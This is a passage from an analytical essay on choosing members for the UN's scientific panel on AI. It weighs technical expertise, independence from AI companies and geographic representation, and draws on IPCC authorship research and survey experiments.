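| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, compared with about 10% for the superforecasters. This is some support for putting experts on a panel, since near-term capabilities are a large part of what it must assess.

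This is not strong support. Progress was faster than most people expected on all four outcomes, so anyone generally optimistic about AI would have scored well without special insight. Across all the subjects in the tournament, the institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. The AI questions were also about test scores, where technical knowledge should help most, so the results did not show whether AI researchers can predict effects on employment or education.

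The groups disagreed far more on long-term risk. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. The institute later found no clear relationship between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so a panel can't settle the dispute by siding with whoever did better on the benchmarks.

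More recently, people who study frontier systems seem to have underestimated the pace of progress again, as they did with the benchmarks. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's team had not expected AI to accelerate research substantially, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about two times, though the figures may not measure quite the same thing. A panel should therefore treat its experts' forecasts as one input, with wide ranges, and might benefit from asking some practiced forecasters too.

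### How much expertise is available outside companies

Independent organizations have much of the skill that panelists would need under this argument. For example, the Safety Report's doubling time for software tasks comes from a METR study. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, works with the British institute, and gives technical help to the European AI Office.

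METR's criticism of an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February 2026, shows what outsiders can do. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company had relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic. In May, METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was one weakness because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had also found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated, meaning that their estimates do not match what happens.

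People who understood both AI research and surveys, and who were free to publish unwelcome conclusions, could have made nearly all of that criticism without a job at a frontier company. An Anthropic employee on an assessment panel might have seen the same flaws but would have found it harder to put them in writing.

But independence from companies is a matter of degree. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration study, but it used free tokens (credit for running the company's models) and could not have done the work without the company's cooperation. That may be why Tucker and colleagues counted estimates of the doubling time as "developer-adjacent" evidence. The label is reasonable as long as nobody takes it to mean that METR writes what developers want, since its reviews of Anthropic suggest that it doesn't.

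A panel can also get expert advice without giving the adviser a seat. The UN panel is allowed to form working groups and consult outside experts informally, so its members could ask a company engineer how a test works and then write the passage themselves. They would need to know enough to ask the right question and recognize an evasive answer. Any group that writes about capabilities and safety therefore probably needs a few people with hands-on experience of training or testing AI models. These people don't need to be a majority of the panel, and a chapter on agriculture or child safety may not need any.

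Choosing independent testers over company staff would reduce the conflicts of interest, but it would do little for geographic representation. METR is in California, and the government institute with the closest access to frontier models is British. The UN panel has found some practical experience elsewhere. Leslie Teo, its member from Singapore, leads the development of SEA-LION, Southeast Asia's largest open-source language model. SEA-LION is not a frontier system, but people who build a model like it learn many of the same lessons about training data and misleading test scores.

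## Why insist on broad geographic representation?

A panelist like Leslie Teo, who has both regional background and technical experience, is easy to justify. It is harder to choose between a specialist in testing frontier models and, say, a researcher who knows how Ugandan clinics use AI but has never trained a model. People who would sometimes choose the researcher make three arguments. First, AI affects people everywhere, so it would be unfair to exclude them from judging it. Second, panelists from a region know about conditions, languages and harms that outsiders miss. Third, governments discount findings that nobody from their part of the world helped to write.

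These arguments support choosing different candidates, though speakers often conflate them. Any citizen of a neglected country could fill a seat meant to ensure fairness to that country. Someone who has worked there recently, even a foreigner, would be a better choice for local knowledge, and someone governments trust would be a better choice for persuasion.

### Does fairness require seats?

The Group of 77 (2026), the negotiating bloc of developing countries, appealed to fairness on February 12, the day the General Assembly appointed the UN panel. In a statement that Uruguay delivered for the group and China, it called for "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance". Iran's representative said that the "voice of developing countries must be heard", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection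 Unit Members* (2026).

Both remarks are more about governance than about who sits on the panel. The Group of 77 wanted the selection process to be "transparent, inclusive, and merit-based, while ensuring regional and academic diversity", and did not suggest that merit should matter less.

Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, said the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would enable all states, "regardless of their technological capacity, to engage on an equal footing". This concerns what governments can do with the findings rather than who sits on the panel. Forty experts from California could in principle write a report that achieved it, provided that every government could read the report. The UN panel does not yet meet that condition. It offers its executive summary in the six official UN languages, but the full July report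 only in English and French, so an official who reads only Arabic gets about three pages of a report of nearly 60.

The fairness argument for broad geographic representation rests on three premises: that AI affects people who have no say in how companies build it, that these people deserve a part in judging it, and that a panelist from their country gives them one. The third premise is the weakest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members with 37 nationalities, so 156 of the UN's 193 member states have no citizen on it, and a panel that included every country would be too large to write a report together. A panelist from Senegal might speak up for Mali too, but Malians did not choose that person and can't give them instructions. In its FAQ, the panel states that it represents no country or group of countries, but it also promises underrepresented regions "a voice".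 Both statements can be true only if having a voice means less than having a representative.

Every government could take part if governments reviewed drafts and helped choose the questions, as they do at the IPCC. Developing countries wanted some government involvement. Oweke, who negotiated for them, recalls that they argued for a loose link that would let governments guide the panel on administration and governance, and for more involvement in nominating experts. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. The UN General Assembly settled on hearing from the co-chairs up to twice a year, with no right to review drafts.

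The first of these sessions, on June 19, gave countries without a panelist little influence over the report. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatically generated record, shows more than 30 delegations speaking, with a limit of five minutes for a group and three for a country. Algeria's delegate announced two questions but had time for only one before the microphone went off. The panel published its report 12 days later, so even a good question could hardly have changed it.

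Review rights and a say over the questions would therefore answer the fairness argument more directly than seats do, since all 193 states could have them. But these rights would go to governments rather than to the people AI affects, and an authoritarian government's comments may do nothing for its citizens. Review also favors countries that have enough specialists to do it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance. Many of them would gain little from a right to comment on a technical draft. A panelist from their region, with months to work on the text, might do more for their interests. Seats are a reasonable second best while governments can't agree on review rights. The panel has also offered to take on new tasks that member states set, which could give states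 a real say over the questions if they use the offer.

### What local panelists know

China's representative came closer to the knowledge argument on February 12, asking that the panel's working methods and outputs reflect the experiences and needs of countries in different regions and at different stages of development, the United Nations reported. This argument justifies broad geographic representation on the panel only if AI works differently from place to place, published research misses some of the differences, and local panelists know about them.

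Decent evidence suggests that AI's effects differ from place to place. The July report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI contrasts the United States, where employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, with Denmark, where data show AI having almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel treats this as evidence that institutions matter, although the American figure covers only young workers, which may explain part of the gap. The panel also warns that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. A frontier specialist who tested a model's safeguards only in English could easily overestimate them.

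Published research also probably misses a lot. According to the panel, evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-language settings, and economic studies lean toward large firms and formal jobs, so a street trader in Kampala, for example, rarely appears in the data. The panel suggested that an AI-powered scam in East Africa might use mobile money platforms in local languages, and that safeguards may not fit local patterns of use. It gave no source for the scam example, but a panelist from the region would be more likely to think of it than an engineer in San Francisco.

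Nationality is an unreliable guide to who has this knowledge. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that many members are "hybrid", living in one country but moving between several, according to UN Transcripts. Knowledge of how people use AI goes out of date much faster than knowledge of a language. Someone who emigrated 15 years ago still speaks the language and probably understands the schools and hospitals, but they have never lived in their home country with the technology the panel is assessing, because ChatGPT came out only in late 2022.

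Research interests may be a better guide than nationality to what panelists know about neglected languages. Panelists co-wrote two of the studies on these languages that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited. Tuka Alhanai, who is Emirati, co-wrote one on improving language models' performance in African languages. Anna Korhonen, who is Finnish, co-wrote one on the hierarchy that AI is creating among the world's languages. A selection committee that considered only nationality would overlook this knowledge in both of them.

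The panel can also make only limited use of local knowledge, because its mandate is to synthesize existing research, and a panelist's own observations are not research. Any careful reader can use studies that already exist. For example, the panel reported that AI had helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and that the screening worked because an existing care network provided follow-up treatment. A Canadian could have learned this from the medical journal that published the screening study. When there are no studies, a local panelist can point out the gap, track down reports in local languages, and stop colleagues from generalizing from American data. This work is useful, but narrower than telling the panel what life with AI is like in a city such as Kampala.

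Several governments have asked the panel to draw on local knowledge without asking for seats on it. At the June session, Indonesia wanted the panel to engage researchers in the Global South and expand its regional case studies. In its *EU Statement* (2026), the European Union asked how the panel would capture evidence from developing countries, where data is scarcer, and take account of the research agendas of institutions with fewer resources. Bengio told the session that the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts. The panel has 40 seats and could consult hundreds of researchers, but outside experts can't insist on changes to the text.

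### Do governments discount findings made without them?

Oweke gives the fullest account of the uptake argument, which is that governments regard institutions as legitimate when they see them as responsive to their priorities, representative of diverse national contexts, and attentive to the politics around their decisions. Rich countries make similar claims. Britain's representative said in February that trust in the panel's independence, rigor, and ability to reflect diverse perspectives was essential "for its reports to be widely utilized". India's ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), went further in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, saying that the panel's credibility would depend partly on "geographically representative assessments".

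These claims leave open how a panel should earn trust. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) contrasted the UN panel with a G7 meeting where heads of state and technology executives took part while the rest of the world looked on. Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, argued that rigor alone is not enough and that how far AI goes will depend on how much people trust it. She proposed linking separate efforts (including a forthcoming safety report from the Global South), strengthening the institutes that test AI, and investing in open science. But a panel could follow all these proposals whatever its members' nationalities.

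Governments notice who is on the panel. In June, Poland's delegate was "happy and proud" that a Polish citizen was a member, and the United Arab Emirates made a similar remark about Alhanai. But Indonesia, Kenya and Nepal, which have no citizens on the panel, also welcomed its work. The United States, which has two, objected to the whole effort. These examples suggest that a government may support the panel without having a citizen on it, and that having one doesn't guarantee support. Diplomatic courtesies are weak evidence, though, and the record of earlier assessments is a better test. A country with no members may also still care whether its region has some.

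### Whose acceptance matters?

The uptake argument also assumes that representation wins over the governments whose acceptance matters. Whether it does depends on what those governments could do with a finding. Suppose the panel reports that chatbots give children dangerous advice in many languages. Each government can change what its schools buy, so the finding does more good the more governments believe it. If the panel reports that developers can't reliably control their newest models, the most direct response is to change how companies train and release them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15% was in China. Acceptance by the other 191 member states would help, because their customers and regulators have some influence over companies, but it would be a poor substitute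 for acceptance by the United States and China.

China supports the panel, but the United States called it a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate in February. The American delegate said the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence, and complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, according to the Inquirer. The administration has since broadened its position, rejecting a global governance framework for AI in June, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected international regulation of AI, according to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

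Including more American frontier researchers seems unlikely to have won the panel American support, because most of the objection was to the UN's involvement, which changing the panel's members can't fix. A clearer account of the selection might have answered the complaint about transparency, though. Broad representation has probably lost the panel little support in Washington, and it has not gained the panel any.

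The panel also needs acceptance to survive. The UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote, may decide in a 2027 review whether to continue it. The developing countries' bloc has 134 members, enough for a majority by itself. If those countries lost confidence in the panel, it might not last long enough to persuade anyone else.

### Why the same choice can win one audience and lose another

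Cash and colleagues treated legitimacy as a perception, and governments judge fairness by different standards. Many developing countries look for equal standing among states, so a role for governments reassures them. Many rich countries worry mainly about political interference, so the same role makes them suspicious. This difference was central to the negotiations that Oweke describes.

Individual appointments can have the same effect. Ukraine supported the panel but expressed "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, the United Nations reported. Ukraine's representative said the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a role managing a leading state-owned bank, and raised a possible conflict of interest. Russia presumably thought the appointment made the panel more representative. A panel that seats nominees from rival states will often face this problem.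 A strict conflict-of-interest process could help by giving both sides a standard other than nationality.

Developing countries' governments also disagreed about what the panel was for. In June the Group of 77 asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China wanted practical ones. India had aligned itself with the group's statement but warned the panel against "policy prescription". Bengio agreed with India's reading of the mandate. More panelists from developing countries would not have resolved this disagreement.

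### Are panelists there to represent anyone?

A skeptic could accept most of this and still object that a scientist's job on a panel is to weigh evidence. The doubling time of a benchmark score is the same in Nairobi and Berlin. If panelists start to speak for countries, readers will wonder whether a finding reflects the data or a political bargain, and the panel will lose the independence that made it worth consulting. Bengio made a similar argument in June, saying that governments should bring their preferences and values to the Global Dialogue and that a panel that took on this role "would be very quickly politicized", according to UN Transcripts. Ressa added that members had reached agreement across national lines with remarkable ease. If so, nationality may matter less to the findings than advocates of representation suppose.

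Supporters of broad representation usually reply that values enter before anyone makes a recommendation, starting with the choice of questions. Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel had highlighted the parts of the scientific literature that matter for policy, and deciding which parts matter is partly a value judgment. Ressa says members from the Global South had a strong voice in looking for AI's opportunities, which is also what India wanted.

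Values also affect how much evidence a panel requires before it issues a warning. Philosophers of science call this inductive risk. Suppose the evidence gives a probability *p* that an AI tool for medical advice is harmful. Let *M* be how bad it is to miss a harm, and *F* how bad it is to raise a false alarm, which keeps a useful tool from patients. Warning is the better choice when *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

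In a country with plenty of doctors, a false alarm does little damage. If missing a real harm is four times as bad as a false alarm, the panel should warn once the probability of harm passes 20%. Where there are few doctors, losing a useful tool might be twice as bad as missing a harm, and the threshold rises to about 67%. If the same evidence puts the probability at 40% in both countries, a flat statement that the tool is unsafe would be useful in the first but misleading in the second.

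Panels should report figures like the 40% wherever they can and let each government apply its own threshold, as a skeptic might suggest. But few findings come with such a clear number, and somebody still has to decide which tools to examine and which harms to count.

The reply therefore rebuts the claim that panelists only weigh evidence. It is weaker as an argument for geographic representation, because disagreements about values often have little to do with geography. Salvaggio's objection to the panel's definition of AI, for example, is about developers' responsibility and could divide two professors in the same department. A computer scientist in Lagos may also have more in common with a colleague in Zurich than with a Lagos market trader.

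A seat does give panelists one power that consultation doesn't, the right to put a disagreement in the report. Each member of the UN panel could read the whole July report before publication and have a disagreement stated at the end, though nobody could veto the majority's view. A panelist who thought the report's threshold for warnings was wrong for poor countries could have said so there. No one did. Ressa told governments that a text on which 40 people agree shows "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", so some members probably had stronger views than the ones they signed.

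## Has broader representation made earlier assessments more trusted and more used?

If the uptake argument is right, governments will trust and use an assessment more when people from their part of the world helped write it. The IPCC offers the longest record for testing this, because the Global South's share of its authors has roughly quadrupled since 1990. That record supports the argument, but less than advocates of representation might hope. Indian researchers distrusted the early reports partly because so few Indians had shaped them. In Brazil, though, the involvement of Brazilian scientists did not reliably win officials' trust. It is also hard to tell what the IPCC's broader authorship achieved, because so much else changed over the same period.

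### How the IPCC chooses its authors

Governments elect the bureau that leads each IPCC assessment, and the rules divide its seats among the world's regions. The IPCC then asks each government's contact office, often an environment ministry or weather service, to nominate authors. Observer organizations such as the World Meteorological Organization can also nominate people, and the bureau makes the final choice. In August 2025, the IPCC announced that the bureau had appointed 664 of 3,771 nominees (about 18%) for the seventh assessment.

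According to *Participant Diversity* (2022), a book chapter on the IPCC's authors, the IPCC's bureau must put expertise first when it chooses authors. It must also aim for a range of views, a balance of regions and of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and veterans. Each writing team should have at least one member from a developing country, and normally two or more. Above that low minimum, the bureau uses its judgment. In *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, Tandon (2023) quoted Ko Barrett, then a vice-chair, as saying that the IPCC had no quota for gender or nationality.

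Governments handle nominations differently. Adam Standring, a researcher who has interviewed dozens of IPCC authors, told Tandon that some countries just collect applications and send them on, while in others a candidate has to be "friendly" to the government. One African author never heard back from the national contact office and had to apply through an international organization.

Yamina Saheb, a French-Algerian energy analyst who works in Paris, approached the French office about becoming an IPCC author and was warned that the competition would be extremely tough. She followed the office's advice to apply through Algeria instead, and the IPCC bureau appointed her. The IPCC lists her as an Algerian citizen working in France. Her appointment broadened the authorship by nationality and nominating country, but not by workplace. An official in Algiers who knew this might not see her appointment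 as a sign that Algeria had shaped the report.

### How much the authorship has changed

Carbon Brief, a climate news site, has made the most complete count of IPCC authors. *IPCC’s special report on cities is its first with majority-women authorship team* (Tandon, 2025) covers every report since 1990, and *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) adds the authors whom the bureau chose in 2025. The IPCC publishes its own figures for the last two cycles.

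| Share of authors | First report (1990) | Sixth cycle | Seventh cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the Global South (Tandon) | 10% | 38% | 42% |
| Citizens of Global South countries (Tandon) | – | – | 50% |
| From developing countries or economies in transition (IPCC) | – | 44% | 51% |

The IPCC's figures are higher than the workplace count, probably in part because "economies in transition" include some European countries that Carbon Brief places in the Global North.

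Poorer countries gained less. Countries that the World Bank classes as low or lower-middle income, including India, supplied only 14% of authors in the sixth cycle, according to *Participant Diversity*. In the seventh, Africa has about 70 authors and South America about 80, while Europe has more than 200. The working group on physical science has consistently had the smallest share of Global South authors. It is probably the group most like frontier AI research, since climate modeling needs expensive computers and has a fairly small community of specialists.

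*Participant Diversity* attributes the overall rise to lobbying by countries such as Brazil, China and India, the growth of research in developing countries, and the IPCC's efforts to train new experts. In Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*, IPCC chair Jim Skea also credited stronger science in China, India, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya.

These causes make the uptake argument hard to test. A country that builds up its climate science gets more IPCC authors and also more advisers at home who can read and judge a report. Its government might come to trust the IPCC because of those advisers, whether or not the authors made any difference.

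### Which people fill the seats

*Who Participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and Why* (Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar, 2011) counted authors by country in the panel's first four assessments, from 1990 to 2007. Europeans and North Americans made up more than 75% of the 4,394 author entries. About 45% of countries had never supplied an author, all of them in a UN climate treaty category made up mostly of developing countries.

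They then used a regression, a statistical method for separating the influence of several factors, and found that income per head, population, higher education and speaking English all predicted a country's number of authors. Among countries the treaty classes as developing, English-speaking ones had 2.5 times the participation of the others. African countries had more authors than their wealth and education would predict, and Asian and South American countries had fewer. The small island states of Oceania were the most underrepresented, although rising seas threaten some of them more than almost any other country.

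These results explain who gets selected, but they don't measure whether the selection made anyone trust the reports more. They suggest that a selection committee looking for "the Global South" will tend to find people from its richer and English-speaking parts unless it makes a deliberate effort to recruit more widely.

Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016), in *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, used CVs to find where those who wrote the fifth assessment's volume on cutting emissions had trained, and mapped who had published with whom. More of the authors had trained in the United States and Britain than in any other countries, though the official list showed a more varied set of nationalities and workplaces. Co-authorship was uneven too. In a plain-language summary, *Who writes international climate change reports?*, Corbera suggested that the shortage of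 authors trained in the South may be a structural problem that the IPCC can't fix.

When panelists trained abroad, a list of their nationalities is weaker evidence that they come from separate scientific communities, and a government that distrusts Western institutions may take into account where its nationals studied. Someone trained abroad can still represent their country well, and a Kenyan who studied at Oxford may be the person Kenya's government wants.

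Once appointed, authors from developing countries often have less influence than would be proportionate to their numbers. An IPCC task group on gender surveyed 1,520 contributors, and Tandon reported that only 65% of the 533 who replied agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully. Authors work unpaid and in English, and many of the journals they need charge subscriptions that universities in poor countries can't afford. Debra Roberts, a South African who co-chaired a working group in the sixth cycle, said that the authors with the fewest resources had noticeably dropped off as the work dragged on. *Adverse Climate*, a collection of authors' own accounts from that cycle, describes similar barriers.

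If the uptake argument is right, authors' attendance should matter, because a government can hardly gain much confidence from an author who had stopped attending, unless it looks only at the list of names.

### Distrust in India and Brazil

The most detailed evidence that underrepresentation leads to distrust comes from India in the 1990s. Kandlikar and Sagar used detailed interviews to study how Indian climate researchers worked and what they thought of the IPCC. They published the research in *Climate Change Science and Policy* (1997) and later as *Climate Change Research and Analysis in India* (1999).

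In 1990, five Indians took part in the physical science volume, compared with 110 Americans and 62 Britons. By 1995, there were three Indians and 158 Americans. India had more participants in the volumes on impacts (14) and economics (seven). Many Indian researchers objected to unequal participation, funding and influence over the agenda. Some worried that by taking part they would endorse an unfair process presented as a global "consensus". Kandlikar and Sagar also complained that the IPCC had ignored the effects of changes in monsoons, on which hundreds of millions of people depend, a failure of salience as well as legitimacy.

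More invitations would not have solved much of this. All of India's IPCC business went through one person in the environment ministry, who also handled other treaties, so requests for authors sometimes never reached qualified people. A leading monsoon modeler, already an IPCC lead author, had tried for five years to get a $10,000 computer. He and his students shared eight workstations with 2,500 other students and 1,000 faculty.

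The study's best example of distrust that had consequences is the dispute over methane from rice fields. The US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated India's emissions by applying measurements from Europe and North America. Indians worried about the political implications of foreign analyses, and the Indian government paid for a national campaign of field measurements, which pointed to much lower emissions. The IPCC's best estimate for rice worldwide later fell from 100 to 60 million tons a year, though not as far as the Indian work suggested. India could dispute the numbers effectively because it had its own data, which a few more seats on the assessment panel would not have supplied.

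Kandlikar and Sagar mostly described the views of scientists in one country, India, when its government paid little attention to climate change. They didn't compare it with a similar country that had many authors. Their work makes it plausible that exclusion causes resentment, but it can't show that inclusion would have led the Indian government to use the reports. *Participant Diversity* reports that Frank Biermann, a political scientist who wrote about geographic representation in "Whose Experts?" (2006), had also heard participants from developing countries criticize global assessments for imposing a Northern view of the problem.

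IPCC leaders recognized that national leaders were unlikely to accept an assessment unless scientists from their own countries had taken part, as the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen reported in *Brazilian Climate Epistemers' Multiple Epistemes*. Including those scientists can win a government's acceptance only if the government trusts them.

The theory behind broad participation assumes that scientists and decision makers in the same country trust each other and interpret evidence in similar ways. In *A Science-Policy Interface in the Global South*, Lahsen found that this assumption can fail. Through ethnographic research in Brazil, she followed a dispute among researchers over whether the Amazon absorbs more carbon than it releases, a question that mattered for climate diplomacy. Scientists and decision makers there did not trust each other or interpret the evidence in similar ways, and they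 fought over the question. Including a Brazilian author could not make a report credible to an official who distrusted that author.

This was one dispute, in a country with unusually large interests at stake, so it shows only that participation can fail to produce trust, not how often it does. It still counts against an assumption that AI researchers have started to make. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, argued that a process that convinces AI scientists would probably convince policymakers too. Brazil's officials had access to scientists who were convinced, but did not simply defer to them.

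### Has use followed representation?

The IPCC's 1990 report had one of the most direct uses of any scientific assessment, though 10% of its authors came from the Global South. Governments drew on it when they negotiated the UN climate treaty that they adopted in 1992. The IPCC's influence has not simply risen with its share of authors from the Global South, as it should have if representation were the main driver of uptake.

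The IPCC's seventh assessment has the most representative set of authors so far, but in 2025 governments still could not agree on when it should appear. They had agreed on the work plans for the fifth and sixth assessments with little difficulty. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* reports that one camp wanted the reports ready for the next global stocktake, a review of progress on climate change under the Paris Agreement.

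Neither case is a fair test of whether broader representation makes assessments more trusted and used. In 1990 the report was new and the treaty required little of most countries. The timeline dispute was about dates, and the bureau had only just appointed the authors. Still, both are a reminder that political stakes can easily outweigh any effect of who wrote the text.

The United States is a clearer counterexample. It has 55 authors in the seventh cycle, more than any country except Britain. Yet Tandon recounted that in February 2025 President Trump pulled the American delegation out of a meeting to plan the assessment and told federal scientists to stop working on it. Having authors did not make the government more willing to take part, just as having two members on the UN panel did not win its support.

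People inside the IPCC still tend to think representation matters for the panel's influence. One contributor quoted in *Participant Diversity* said that half a dozen white European men could write a good climate report, but it would have a fraction of the impact. This testimony is informed and deserves some weight, but people who have spent years on a process designed around that idea would be likely to believe it anyway.

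People used the first report of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI, published in 2016, even though its panel was narrow. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*, Grosz and Stone (2018) admitted that a rushed schedule had left the 17-member panel less diverse by region and field than they wanted, and that some readers had noticed. But the report helped shape a series of White House workshops, people asked to translate it into several languages, and Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak at the announcement of a national AI strategy. Grosz and Stone helped run the project, so they had reason to stress its successes. The panel had also limited the report mainly to North American cities, which probably made its narrow membership less of a problem.

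### What a government gains from having authors

A government with authors on a report may accept it more readily because the report reflects more of what that government wanted. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, tested part of this idea on the IPCC's 2022 volume on cutting emissions. Before governments approve the summary line by line, they send written comments on a draft, and the authors decide what to change.

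Crippa and Bayer collected 4,954 comments and analyzed about 3,650 that each made one substantive point about one passage. They matched each comment to the authors responsible for that passage and counted how many of those authors worked in the commenting country. Then they compared how the same government's comments fared on different passages, and how different governments' comments fared on the same passage. These comparisons rule out the simplest objection, that rich countries have more authors and also write better comments.

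In their model, a government's comment had a 43% chance of changing the text if the relevant team included no academics working in that country, and a 63% chance if they made up about a third of the team. Both figures are higher than the share of all comments that authors took up, about 31%, so the gap between them is more informative than their levels. The chance that a comment led to a deletion rose from 4% to 8%, although this result was statistically less certain.

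Direct government pressure doesn't seem to explain the pattern, which nearly disappeared among authors outside universities and research institutes, some of whom worked for ministries. Crippa and Bayer think that academics favor their home governments for the sake of appointments, reputation and research funding. A more innocent explanation is that academics who work in a country may understand its government's comments better, or know the evidence behind them.

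Their experiment did not settle the matter. They invited 1,201 current and former IPCC authors to take a survey, and 225 did. Each respondent saw six invented statements, each with a government comment, and half the comments were attributed to the respondent's own government. The source had no detectable effect on whether respondents accepted a comment. Crippa and Bayer suggest that favoritism disappears when one person has to answer for a decision, whereas real author teams decide together and can appeal to the underlying report. That may be right, but we would also expect a null result if the pattern in the real comments had some other cause.

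If authors do favor their home governments, representation could increase uptake through bias. Governments with authors would like the text better, and governments without them would have good reason to discount it. Governments don't review the UN panel's drafts, so having a member on the panel mostly can't give them this benefit.

### Experiments on who sits on a panel

Unlike historical cases, experiments can isolate the effect of a body's membership. Researchers describe the same body to different people, change only who sits on it, and ask how legitimate it seems.

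In *Descriptive Legitimacy and International Organizations*, Chow and Han told Americans about a UN refugee agency team investigating US policy at the Mexican border. Respondents generally saw a team balanced by race and gender as the most legitimate, and greater diversity consistently made them trust the team more and see it as fairer. The effect depended on what the team reported. *Race, Representation, and the Legitimacy of International Organizations* describes an experiment in three countries in which learning that an organization's leader was Black significantly raised the organization's legitimacy among Black respondents but made little difference among white respondents.

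The second result is more encouraging for the uptake argument. It suggests that a panel can gain trust among people who see themselves in it without losing much among everyone else. However, the experiments tested race rather than nationality, and rivalry between states may reduce trust in ways they would miss. Li argues that a key decision maker from a rival superpower can make an international body seem less legitimate to the other power's public. Li tested this with a US survey that varied the nationality of a World Court judge who cast the tie-breaking vote against the United States. An AI panel with both American and Chinese members faces a version of this problem, though two members out of 40 are much less conspicuous than a judge with the deciding vote.

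Trust also depends on more than membership. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, a four-country survey experiment that covered climate bodies among others, found that people care about both how an organization works and what it achieves.

All of these experiments asked members of the public to react immediately to a short description. Officials who read an AI assessment have ministries, allies and industries to consider, and may spend months on it. Crippa and Bayer's respondents were much closer to the assessment process, but they write assessments, and the governments that receive them might behave differently.

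### How far the climate record applies to AI

The IPCC had decades to earn trust. It appointed its current authors in August 2025 and expects their first volumes in mid-2028. An author from a country with little climate research can learn the work in one cycle and lead a chapter in the next. The UN's AI panel reports every year to governments that may decide its future in 2027, so it will have to rely more than the IPCC did on whatever trust its members bring at the start.

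Climate evidence is also mostly public, and countries can gather some of it themselves, as India did in its rice fields. But no Indian ministry can measure what happens inside an American company's unreleased model. Representation could therefore matter more for AI, because governments that can't check a finding have little to judge it by except who signed it. But it could also be less useful, because a panelist from Delhi who hasn't seen the company's data either can only pass on other people's confidence in the finding.

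Size may be the most important difference. The first IPCC report had around 100 authors, nearly 30% of them American. By the sixth, Americans made up only about 10% of the authors but numbered 74. The IPCC reduced the American share while more than doubling the number of Americans, so it never had to choose between breadth and established expertise the way a 40-seat panel does.

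## Do panelists from different places reach different conclusions?

A panel that replaces some specialists to gain breadth loses less accuracy if the newcomers make different mistakes. AI researchers who studied in Asia expect human-level AI sooner than those who studied in North America, so background predicts some judgments. But the gap varies a good deal between questions, and surveys have reached too few researchers from Africa and Latin America to show whether their views differ.

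### Regional gaps in expert surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) found the widest gap, in a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or the International Conference on Machine Learning. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those who had studied in Asia gave this a 50% chance within 30 years, and those who had studied in North America within 74. The two countries with the most respondents were even further apart, at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

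"Asian" here means that someone took their first degree in Asia, and many of these people had since left Asia. The 2016 gap may therefore reflect early training, or who emigrates, more than what people see around them in Beijing or Seoul.

The gap also depended heavily on the task. Grace and colleagues asked when it would become feasible to automate particular jobs, and these were the median answers, in years from 2016:

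| Job | Studied in Asia | Studied in Europe | Studied in North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| All occupations | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

Asian and North American respondents nearly agreed on when AI could replace truck drivers, and Europeans expected AI research to be automated earlier than the other groups did. The Asian group expected AI to be able to do every occupation about five years before it could do AI research, which is impossible because AI research is itself an occupation. These were rough guesses about a distant future, so a panel shouldn't read much into any single number.

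Later surveys found the same pattern, but with a smaller difference. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 296 responses, most of them from late 2019. When the analysis accounted only for demographics, researchers who had studied in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America. Region was no longer statistically significant when the analysis also accounted for how the question was asked.

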